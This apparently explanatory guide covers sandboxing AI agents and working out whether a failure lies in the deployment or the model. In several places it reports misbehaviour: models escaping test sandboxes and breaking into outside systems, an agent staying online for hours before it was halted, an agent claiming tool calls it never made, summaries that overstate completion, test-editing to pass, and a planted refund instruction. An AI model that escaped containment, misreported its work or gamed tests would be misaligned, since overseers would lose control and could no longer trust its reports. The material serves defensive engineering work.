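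Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes a developer who asked Claude to organise the packages in an old code repository and approved the cleanup command it suggested. The command also deleted the contents of the developer's home folder, including documents, downloads and saved passwords. The error was visible only to someone who read the command to the end. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have blocked the deletions in the home folder, whether or not the developer read the command.

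With the sandbox turned on, Claude Code no longer has to ask permission for actions inside the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much safer the agent became, but a person is more likely to read each request when there are fewer of them, and the sandbox contains many of the mistakes that reviewers previously had to catch.

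Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often during a run, which seems to be how they supervise it. This only works if they notice that the agent has gone off course. Anthropic expects that to get harder as agents write more complex commands and people run several agents at once.

An agent should need human approval only for the few actions that affect things outside the sandbox and are hard to undo, such as emailing the finished supplier report to the board. The reviewer also has to be able to judge the request. An accountant can tell whether the report is ready to send but probably can't assess a command that deletes temporary files, so the sandbox's settings should determine in advance whether the agent can run it. Software that automatically blocks individual actions can supplement the sandbox but will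 miss some harmful ones.

### How a sandbox changes reliability

Suppose one run in 500 includes a destructive command and the operator makes 100 runs a day, so the agent issues such a command every five days on average. A team may spend a day restoring the live accounts if the command reaches them, but the operator loses only one run if it reaches a disposable copy. The sandbox's main benefit is that it sharply reduces the damage from these mistakes. It doesn't change how often the agent makes them, so average success and pass^k may stay the same.

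A sandbox can also start every run from the same saved files, software versions and data. If two runs then produce different results, the operator can rule out a file left behind by an earlier run as the cause. It is harder to keep the live internet the same from run to run. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now uses a stored copy of the web when training its most advanced models. OpenAI did this for security, but a stored copy also gives every run the same pages.

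However, identical conditions don't guarantee identical results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores for the same setup varied even when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. Repeated runs are therefore necessary even in a perfectly repeatable sandbox.

The sandbox can also cause failures. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut it down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end a run.

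Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed. The team ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, and kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
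| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 percentage points |

Tripling the limit prevented nearly two thirds of the errors but didn't reliably raise the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. An operator therefore can't assume that a 6% crash rate lowers the success rate by six percentage points.

Between the tripled limit and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a full set of data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves using only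 the standard library. A resource limit can therefore favour one model over another, and an operator who changes the limit after choosing a model may need to repeat the comparison.

The effect was smaller on software repairs. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has seen an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested others.

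Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the shutdown limit separately, with enough of a gap that brief spikes don't trigger a shutdown. For a benchmark, the gap should be set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. An operator has less reason to restrict the agent's memory, and can raise the limit as long as the extra successes are worth the cost.

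A program the agent depends on may be missing from the sandbox, or may be a different version from the one on the developer's laptop. Even well-funded teams have trouble with this. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in a software-repair benchmark when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure problems. An operator can't skip customers' jobs that way. The usual remedy is to install everything the job needs before the run starts, which also means the agent doesn't need network access to download it.

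Blocking an address can lower an agent's success rate for good or bad reasons. Cursor, which makes the code editor, found that one model had looked up the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful repairs on a benchmark. Hiding the project's history and restricting internet access cut that model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. The lower scores are a better guide for an operator with new bugs to fix, because nobody has published those fixes yet.

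By contrast, the agent needs current exchange rates for the supplier report. If the sandbox blocks the service that provides them, the agent might use rates from its training data and, without crashing, produce a report with plausible but wrong totals. To make this failure visible, the scaffold should return a clear error showing that the sandbox blocked the request, rather than let it time out, and should log every blocked request. If test runs often hit the same block, either the job needs that access or the agent is doing something it shouldn't.

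### How OpenAI tightened containment in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on cybersecurity tasks left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. It then changed its sandboxes and how it stops a run.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the first changes. OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays available when nobody needs it, and redesigned its networks so that one compromised program would not be enough to reach the internet. The company reported high costs and research delays, and estimated that monitoring added about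 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitored.

These measures did not prevent a second, smaller breach. On 20 September, a research agent used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Still, the agent ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to both that report and *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

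OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting system. Frontier models now train without live internet access, behind three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before public release.

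OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop runs. Once someone decides to halt a job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The halt takes effect in the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too.

The 35-second limit starts only when someone has decided to intervene. In September, detection took at most 15 minutes, so most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate. A faster switch would not have shortened the time people spent deciding. The automatic pause may therefore matter more than the limit, at least for clear violations such as reaching the internet.

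Stopping all output when the control system fails also means that an outage interrupts research that was running normally. OpenAI accepts this for models that have not finished their safety training. A company whose agent answers customers might prefer to let read-only work continue and stop only actions that change something.

Most operators can't copy the full isolation because their agents need access to real systems. Inside OpenAI, too, a model can reach the internet, company messages and source code once employees start to use it in their work, and the company then relies more on training, classifiers and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

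### Policy files that fail silently

Operators often write an agent's limits in a *policy file*, a structured text file that the scaffold or sandbox reads when it starts. A mistake in the file can remove a limit without stopping the agent.

Administrators can use a file called managed-settings.json to control which plugins developers may install in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and whether developers may skip approval prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it every hour. The administrator's settings override the user's own.

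A missing comma can make the whole settings file unreadable. If the administrator misspells the name of a setting, the file stays readable but the rule may have no effect. Leaving out a rule doesn't cause an error, because every setting is optional. In all these cases the agent may keep working, and its successful runs look the same as before, so the administrator might notice the fault only when the agent does something the rule should have blocked.

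In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for these files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A validator catches both problems, but it can't check whether a valid rule matches the administrator's intent or whether a particular session has loaded it. Because of the hourly refresh, a test run right after a change may still use the old policy. Convective recommends starting a fresh session after every change and checking which rules it has loaded.

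A correct policy may also fail to cover everywhere the agent runs. GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July, and warned that any program outside the policy leaves a gap. Copilot's local sandbox, a separate feature, doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines, so an operator who has tested the agent only on a laptop can't assume the same limits apply in the cloud.

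Some tools run without a sandbox when the operating system can't apply one of its rules. Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error instead, which is safer but means an incompatible computer can't run the agent. For an agent that can change important data, an obvious failure at the start is usually better than hours of work without a sandbox.

### Preparing a sandbox for launch

The operator starts by listing what the job needs. A few trial runs on invented data, recording every file, address and login the agent uses, will reveal more of these needs than a planning meeting. The supplier-report agent might need the invoice folder, the purchase-order database, one exchange-rate service and a folder for drafts. The operator then allows access to those and denies everything else.

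Each permission should be as narrow as the job allows. Claude Cowork, for example, can make a folder read-only, let the agent change and delete files in it, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Network permissions are harder to narrow, because allowing an address usually allows every function there. A service that provides exchange rates may also accept uploads. If the job needs only one function, software outside the sandbox can check each request and forward only those that use that function.

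The same method protects credentials. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for the code repository. A separate program outside the sandbox checks that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch, then attaches the real credential. The agent can't leak the real credential because it never holds it. The limited credential should expire soon after the run ends, but not so soon that long runs fail near the end. If normal runs take up to 40 minutes, an hour is a sensible limit. The operator should also be able to cancel the limited credential without locking out the user.

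Wherever possible, an agent should have no access to production data. The supplier-report agent can work from a copy made that morning, with a login that doesn't work on the live database. If an agent has to change live records, it can write its proposed changes to a separate table, and an ordinary program can check them before applying them. That program can reject any batch that deletes records or changes more than, say, 50 of them. Before launch, the operator should also restore a backup to confirm that the backup works.

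The last stage is to test every limit from inside the sandbox, using the agent's account and settings. A test from an administrator's terminal shows only what the administrator can do. For the supplier report, the tests might be as follows.

| Limit | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading an invoice, saving a draft | Changing an invoice, opening the payroll folder |
| Network | Fetching today's exchange rates | Opening any other website |
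| Credentials | Looking up a purchase order | Deleting a purchase order, logging in after the credential expires |
| Memory and time | Processing the largest quarter on record | Continuing past the time limit |
| Halt | Starting a normal run | Producing more output after a halt order |

Both columns are necessary. If the agent can't open a forbidden website, the rule may be working, or the whole network may be down. Fetching the exchange rates successfully shows that the network isn't down. The forbidden tests should use dummy files and records, so that nothing is lost if a limit fails.

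An ordinary script should make these attempts, because a model might decline to open the payroll folder even if it were open, and that would look like a working limit. The operator should run the script after every change to the policy, scaffold or operating system, since an update can disable a rule that used to work. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reviews containment failures from the summer of 2026, including tests in which Claude models reached other companies' systems, and reports that several involved an accidental internet connection or a configuration error. A script that tried to open an outside website before each run could have caught an accidental connection.

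If a forbidden action succeeds, the operator should postpone the launch and fix the limit. The operator should then run the whole script again, because a stricter rule can also block something the job needs.

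## Finding out whether the deployment or the model is at fault

Agents also fail inside sandboxes that work. For example, the supplier-report agent might finish without an error, stay within its permissions and still give a freight total that is far too low. The fault could lie in the scaffold, if it showed the agent only some of the invoices, or in the model, if it had every invoice and added them up wrongly. An operator who misjudges which is at fault could waste money switching models or rewriting the scaffold. The following steps help an operator tell these cases apart, starting with the cheapest.

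### Save the run and confirm that it failed

Before changing anything, the operator should copy the full trajectory and the exact configuration: the versions and settings of the model and scaffold, the instructions, the tool definitions, the permissions and the resource limits. The copy should include the files and database records as they were when the run began, because the agent may have changed them. The copy may contain customers' data, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

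An ordinary activity log may not hold enough information to restart a run. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) describes SymTrace, a recorder that saves the complete prompt, settings, available tools and reply for every model call, and the arguments and result for every tool call. It also saves the order of events, which matters when several agents work at once.

The next step is to check whether the agent failed at all. Microsoft's guidance on failed tests starts with the services the agent depends on, since an expired login can look like a bad decision. It then covers faults in the test itself. The expected answer may be out of date, or an automatic grader may reject "cool water" because the expected answer is "cold water". Microsoft suggests comparing the grader's verdicts with a person's on five to ten cases, and fixing the grader first if they disagree on more than 20%.

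### Compare what the model saw with what was true

The trajectory contains the exact text the model had at each step, which the operator can compare with the real files and records. In the freight example, suppose the invoice file had 260 rows and the scaffold passed on only the first 200, with a one-line notice that it had left out the rest. The model then added up the 200 rows and reported the result as the full total.

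Scaffolds often shorten files this way. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined 67,074 runs of OpenHands, a coding scaffold, and found shortened file views in 31% of them. In 18% of the runs, the agent later edited a file it had seen in shortened form. The agent may not have missed anything in those runs, because it could have requested the rest of the file separately.

The operator should also compare the agent's claims with the record of its tool calls. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that claimed to have started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls.

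### Note how the run ended

| Ending | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| The run broke off | A crash, a timeout or a spending limit | Scaffold and server logs, then the last command the model requested |
| The agent did the work but didn't deliver it | A finished report in the wrong folder | The files as the agent left them, and the delivery instructions |
| The run ended normally with a wrong result | A plausible but incorrect total | The first wrong step in the trajectory |

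The agent's closing message is weak evidence of how the run ended. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle patients' cases, 717 closing summaries clearly claimed that the work was complete. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome.

### Find the first wrong step

A failure often becomes visible long after it began. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but it only carries out a decision the agent made in the previous step.

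The earliest mistake isn't always the right one to investigate, because agents recover from many of their mistakes. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the *critical failure step*, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In an earlier dataset, one run's failure was attributed to a problem with web browsing. The coordinating agent had worked around that problem by switching to a file-reading agent, but it later invented a file path, and the run became unrecoverable at that point. The 44 failed runs from this system contained 295 failures in total, so it is easy to choose the wrong one.

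In the freight example, the first wrong step appears to be the one where the model totals 200 rows as though they were the whole file, but this is still a hypothesis. Even trained annotators sometimes disagree about which step to correct first. When three of them independently reviewed 536 failed runs for Luan and colleagues, all three chose the same step 74% of the time. The operator can test this hypothesis by replaying the run.

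### Replay the step to get a rate

In a *replay*, the scaffold restarts from the saved initial state. Each time the agent calls the model or a tool, the replay software checks that the request matches the record and returns the recorded answer. It does this until the chosen step, so everything before that step is the same as in the original run, and then switches to live calls. Tools that act on the outside world need harmless substitutes, or every replay could send another email or payment.

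Luan and colleagues compared this replay method with rerunning the whole task. A full rerun reproduced the original failure in 68% of attempts, and a replay in 81%. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it reused nine or more. Replay is therefore most useful for long runs. However, it can't prevent external services from behaving differently. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it during the replay because there had been too many requests.

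A single replay provides little evidence. Luan and colleagues also took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times unchanged. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, even though they had set the model to always choose the most likely next token. Shah traces such variation in hosted models to small rounding differences, which depend on how the provider groups requests together.

Suppose the operator replays the freight step 20 times and gets a wrong total 14 times. The failure rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. At that rate, with no repair, a single rerun would succeed 30% of the time, and at least one of three reruns would succeed 66% of the time. If an operator edits the instructions and the task then passes on a single rerun, that is very weak evidence that the edit fixed the problem.

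A rerun may also pass with the original fault still present. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather records, but in one full rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns.

### Change one thing at a time

Once the operator has a failure rate, they can change one thing and replay again to see whether that affects the rate. Causal Agent Replay supports five kinds of test at a chosen step. The first lets the model choose again with nothing changed, which gives the base rate. The others force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model from that point on.

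In the freight example, the operator replaces the shortened invoice list with the full one, and the total is wrong in only 2 of 20 replays. The operator then restores the shortened list and switches to another model, and the total is wrong in 3 of 20. Either change alone reduces the errors, so these tests don't isolate a single cause.

There are two ways to misread such tests. Letting the model choose again at an early step also gives it another chance at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah addresses this by looking for the last step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. The other mistake is to stop at the first success. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If an unchanged replay succeeds 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five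 useless replacements will succeed. Comparing failure rates avoids this problem.

Comparing whole scaffolds requires complete runs on a set of tasks. Replaying from one step works poorly for this too, because a different scaffold would have changed the run from the start. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran 100 research tasks with each of eight pairings of model and scaffold to distinguish failures that recurred with the same model from those that recurred with the same scaffold. An operator can start with four pairings.

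### An example with two models and two scaffolds

The success rates in this example are invented. Scaffold X shortens long files, as in the freight example, and scaffold Y returns them whole. Model A tends to miss the notice that rows are missing, while model B usually requests those rows.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Gain from changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
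| Model B | 78% | 82% | +4 points |
| Gain from changing the model | +18 points | +2 points | |

The operator currently runs model A in scaffold X, which succeeds 60% of the time. Changing either part repairs most of the failures that changing both would repair. If the two gains simply added up, model B in scaffold Y would succeed 60 + 20 + 18 = 98% of the time, but it succeeds only 82% of the time. The difference is the *interaction contrast*:

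(82 − 78) − (80 − 60) = −16 points

The contrast is negative because the two changes mostly fix the same failures. Model B requests missing rows, but this helps little once scaffold Y returns the whole file. A negative contrast can also occur when some tasks are too hard for any pairing, so the operator should read a few trajectories to confirm the explanation.

Testing only some of the combinations in the table would be misleading. An operator who compared the scaffolds using only model B would find a gain of 4 points and might conclude that the scaffold hardly matters. The same comparison using only model A would make the scaffold look like the main problem.

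Changing the scaffold may well be cheaper than changing the model. If the scaffold has a setting that stops it from shortening files, the operator pays for some extra text in each run, while model B might cost several times as much per step. Changing the scaffold also gives a slightly higher success rate, although a 2-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

An operator can choose a repair before knowing exactly how the model and scaffold interact. With 100 independent runs of each pairing, the 95% confidence interval for model A's 20-point gain would run from about 8 to 32 points, enough to justify changing the scaffold. The interval for the interaction contrast would run from −33 to +1, so the operator couldn't yet rule out that the model and scaffold effects simply add up. With 200 runs of each pairing, that interval would narrow to between −28 and −4.

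### Cause and repair are separate questions

The freight total was too low because the scaffold shortened the list and the model overlooked the notice. If either had been different, the agent would probably have given the right total. The scaffold and the model therefore both caused the failure, and the people responsible for each could correctly blame the other.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a model that ran a script in the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input. The scaffold, PI, had no time limit on commands, so the model received no further output. In openJiuwen, a scaffold with a time limit, the same model received error messages, rewrote its script and finished in 11 minutes. Both the model's faulty script and PI's lack of a time limit contributed to the failure. A different model might also have avoided the problem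 in PI. GPT-6 set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in that scaffold, and achieved its best results on two of the benchmarks there.

Across ten pairs of runs in that study, the model itself initiated 180 of the 192 responses to signs of failure. The scaffolds differed mainly in whether the model received a usable signal.

The *Shapley value* is one way to divide the blame between the scaffold and the model. It averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. In the invented example, changing both parts raises success by 22 points. The scaffold adds 20 points if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, so its share is 12. The model adds 18 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, so its share is 10. These shares divide responsibility reasonably, but they are poor predictions of what a repair will do, since changing the scaffold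 alone would gain 20 points rather than 12.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ask which repairs would work. They define a *minimal repair* as a set of changes that restores success when the run is replayed, but fails to if any of the changes is left out. A failure can have several minimal repairs. The freight error has at least two, each a single change: showing the model the whole file, or switching to the other model.

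Suppose a different report counts one invoice twice and also adds tax twice. Either error alone makes the total wrong, so the only minimal repair corrects both. An operator who tried one correction at a time would still get a wrong total each time and might wrongly dismiss both corrections. If no single change helps, the next step is to test pairs.

Testing every pair of changes soon requires too many replays. Li and colleagues reduce the number by tracing which messages could have affected the final result, then testing changes individually before testing pairs. On 90 simulated failures, their method found every minimal repair with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for testing all individual changes and all pairs. In a pilot with a small language model, it matched an exhaustive search in all 24 cases.

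Real failures would be harder to diagnose this way, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and kept a correct version of each message to substitute, which an operator usually won't have. The method also needs an accurate map of how messages depend on each other. When the researchers hid 10% of the connections, the method found the full set of minimal repairs in only about 55% of cases. It tests at most two changes at once, and only considers pairs of messages that come from different agents and don't depend on each other.

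The step that needs repair may also be different from the one that failed. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents planning a family trip with a budget of $3,000. The last agent chose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720, which came to $3,600. Retrying that agent with the same transport couldn't solve the problem, because none of the lodging already found was both suitable for the family and within the remaining $2,280. An earlier agent had to search for more lodging.

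### Signs that point to the deployment or the model

The deployment is probably at fault if the behaviour disappears once the agent has correct information, working tools and an acceptable way to stop, such as asking a person for help or reporting that the job is impossible. Without a way to stop, an agent that can't open the invoice folder may invent a total because the scaffold accepts only a finished report.

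If the behaviour persists after these corrections, the model is probably at fault. Microsoft similarly treats a failure that continues after several changes to the instructions and configuration as a sign that the model or platform is limited. Sharp differences between models in the same deployment also suggest that the model is the cause.

An improvement after correcting the agent's information does not always mean the deployment was at fault, because the correction may do the model's work for it. In *BABA-Bench*, giving agents a verified route through each case raised the share of runs that passed every requirement from 30% to 92% for Gemini Flash, and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark. Finding the route was part of the job, so the improvement shows what the agents found difficult. An operator may still want to supply known routes, since that could be the easiest fix.

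A model's bad habit can also stay hidden when conditions are good. Suppose an agent edits a test to make it pass, but only when it can't fix the code. Removing an impossible test stops this behaviour for now. The agent may still edit the next test it can't pass, so the operator should also block changes to the tests.

Behaviour that persists across tests may come from a part of the deployment that nobody varied, such as a misleading tool description. The parts that stayed the same should be the first parts to check.

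Two models may also perform differently because the scaffold was designed for only one of them. Chen and colleagues cite a user who connected flan-t5-xl, an older open model, to the agent framework LangChain. The model replied in ordinary conversation, and the scaffold crashed because it required labels marking each thought and action. A model that used the labels would have worked, and a scaffold that accepted a wider range of replies might have worked too.

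### What studies of agent faults have found

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the fault studies covered here. The researchers collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects, analysed a sample of 385, and identified 34 types of fault in four groups.

| Part of the agent software | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
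| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An updated library no longer works with the agent |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The scaffold never stops the loop |
| Context and memory | 67 | A program misreads the model's output |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent sends a tool arguments it doesn't support |

The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected (28%). The next most common were changes in the outside software that agents depend on (22%), trouble keeping track of the agent's state (14%) and changes to a model provider's interface (12%).

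Some symptoms were good clues to the cause. Of 28 installation errors, 26 came from changes in outside software. Strange agent behaviour was a weaker clue. Trouble with the agent's state was its most common cause, but accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. An operator who sees an agent repeat itself or forget its role should check the saved state early but not rule out other causes.

These figures come from problems that developers resolved, often by changing code, so they probably leave out many model mistakes that no code change could fix. They therefore don't show that most agent failures come from the deployment. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 84% said the classification covered the faults they had encountered, though one respondent wrote that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong.

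Chen and colleagues studied faults that appear only when the model gives a particular response that the scaffold's code can't handle. In one example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, with a phrase between backticks. The scaffold passed the description to the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command, and the phrase disappeared. Inspecting the model's output alone would have revealed nothing wrong, and the scaffold would have worked with most other descriptions.

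Researchers found 255 such faults among 3,037 widely discussed bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In 108 cases, the agent appeared to work normally but gave a wrong result. It crashed in 71 cases, showed the user an error message instead of an answer in 34, kept attempting the same action in 33, and hung in 9.

The same kind of model behaviour caused different symptoms in different scaffolds. When a model passed unexpected values to a tool, 11 of 12 reported cases in LangChain ended in a crash. Gemini CLI often returned the error so the model could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 cases showed the user a raw error message. Operators therefore can't tell from the symptom alone whether the model or the scaffold needs to change.

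Users and developers often disagreed about how to fix the problem. In 66% of the reports, users complained about the scaffold or proposed a change to it. Developers merged a scaffold fix in 24%, attributed the problem to the model in 15%, and took no clear position in 46%. They did not respond to the rest. In one report, Codex had overwritten a user's own edits, and the user suggested checking whether a file had changed before writing to it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

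Most operators can't retrain the model as OpenAI can, so an operator with the same problem would have to save a backup before every write or give the agent a separate copy of the files, even if the developer is right that a better model is the best long-term fix.

### How far to trust an automatic diagnosis

Reading failed runs takes time. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical run and about 62 hours on all 170. An alternative is to give the trajectory to a language model and ask where the run went wrong.

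*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. The best early methods found the right step only about 14% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On short runs, averaging 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, finding the right step 52% of the time. On longer runs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39%, though the percentages imply that this set held only 28 runs. Models were better at naming the responsible agent, with Claude Opus 5 right on 67% of the short runs and 82% of the long ones.

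Small models may contain more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On short runs, the classifier found the step at fault 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. The classifier requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so it's of little use to an operator who rents a model through an API.

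AgentRx, a tool from Microsoft, gives the judge more evidence. It converts the trajectory to a standard format, and a language model then writes checks based on the tool definitions, any company policy and the events of the run. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, a check can count the kinds in the tool's response. AgentRx applies each check at the relevant steps and records every violation with its evidence. The judge, also a language model, then reads the trajectory along with the violations, a checklist of failure types or both, and identifies the critical step and the type of failure.

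| Kind of run | Right step: judge alone | Right step: AgentRx | Right type: judge alone | Right type: AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 30% | 43% | 31% | 47% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80% | 83% | 59% | 66% |
| Web and file tasks | 33% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier datasets | 52% | 62% | 47% | 59% |

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located the critical step 75% more often, on average, than an adapted version of the Who&When method. Its gains over a judge using the same model without the extra evidence were smaller, between 2 and 13 percentage points. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which describes an earlier version with 115 runs, reports a gain of 23.6 points over simple prompting.

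Even the smaller gains may be overstated, because the AgentRx figures come from whichever configuration did best on each kind of run. On the cloud incidents, the best configuration for finding the step used the checklist but not the recorded violations. Those runs also had a median of three steps, which helps explain the high scores. A cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run, against 5 cents for the judge alone, so cost is rarely a reason to avoid it.

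AgentRx's mistakes can lead an operator to investigate the wrong part of the system. In one cloud incident, a query failed because of a problem with the service it was calling. Most of the recorded violations concerned how the agent had made the query, so they wrongly pointed to the agent. In a web task, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and planned the rest of its work around it. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked a much later step.

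AgentRx also had trouble recognizing failures caused by missing information. Four of its nine failure types describe a problem outside the model's own reasoning: the user left something out, no suitable tool existed, a safety or access rule blocked the agent, or a service was down. By the published percentages, these account for about 45 of the 170 failures. Missing information from the user was the most common type in the customer-service runs, accounting for a third of them. AgentRx never identified this type correctly in the two configurations with a detailed breakdown.

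Detecting a failure is easier than explaining it. Sun and colleagues tested a system that checks each result against the task's requirements while the agents work. About 88% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 79% of the failures. An operator could use such a system to choose which runs to investigate, and a tool like AgentRx to suggest which steps to replay first. Before relying on either, the operator should diagnose about 20 failures by hand and count how often the tool's output matches. The diagnoses would take seven or eight hours at the annotators' pace.

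## Two published failures, diagnosed

In 2026, Anthropic published detailed diagnoses of two of its own failures. The first was a decline in the quality of Claude Code, which the company traced to changes in the scaffold. In the second, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during a series of security tests. Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the test setup, but six weeks later it concluded that the models had also been at fault.

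### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

From early March, some users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Others found it forgetful and repetitive, noticed that it chose odd tools, or used up their allowance faster than expected. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic named three changes as the causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

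| Change to Claude Code | Purpose | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable work |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | Faster restarts | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Telling the model to write less | Shorter output | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

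Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users why. Users disliked the change, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it, so the company restored high effort as the default.

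The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The discount for recently processed text expires after a period of inactivity, so a user who came back after an hour would pay full price for the whole conversation. The change was meant to reduce that cost by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the latest piece, so the agent could see its earlier actions but not the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

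Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the servers had to process it again and the discount no longer applied. Anthropic believes this is why some allowances ran out early. If so, a single bug caused two seemingly unrelated complaints.

The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wrote it for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but Claude Code also sent it to two older models.

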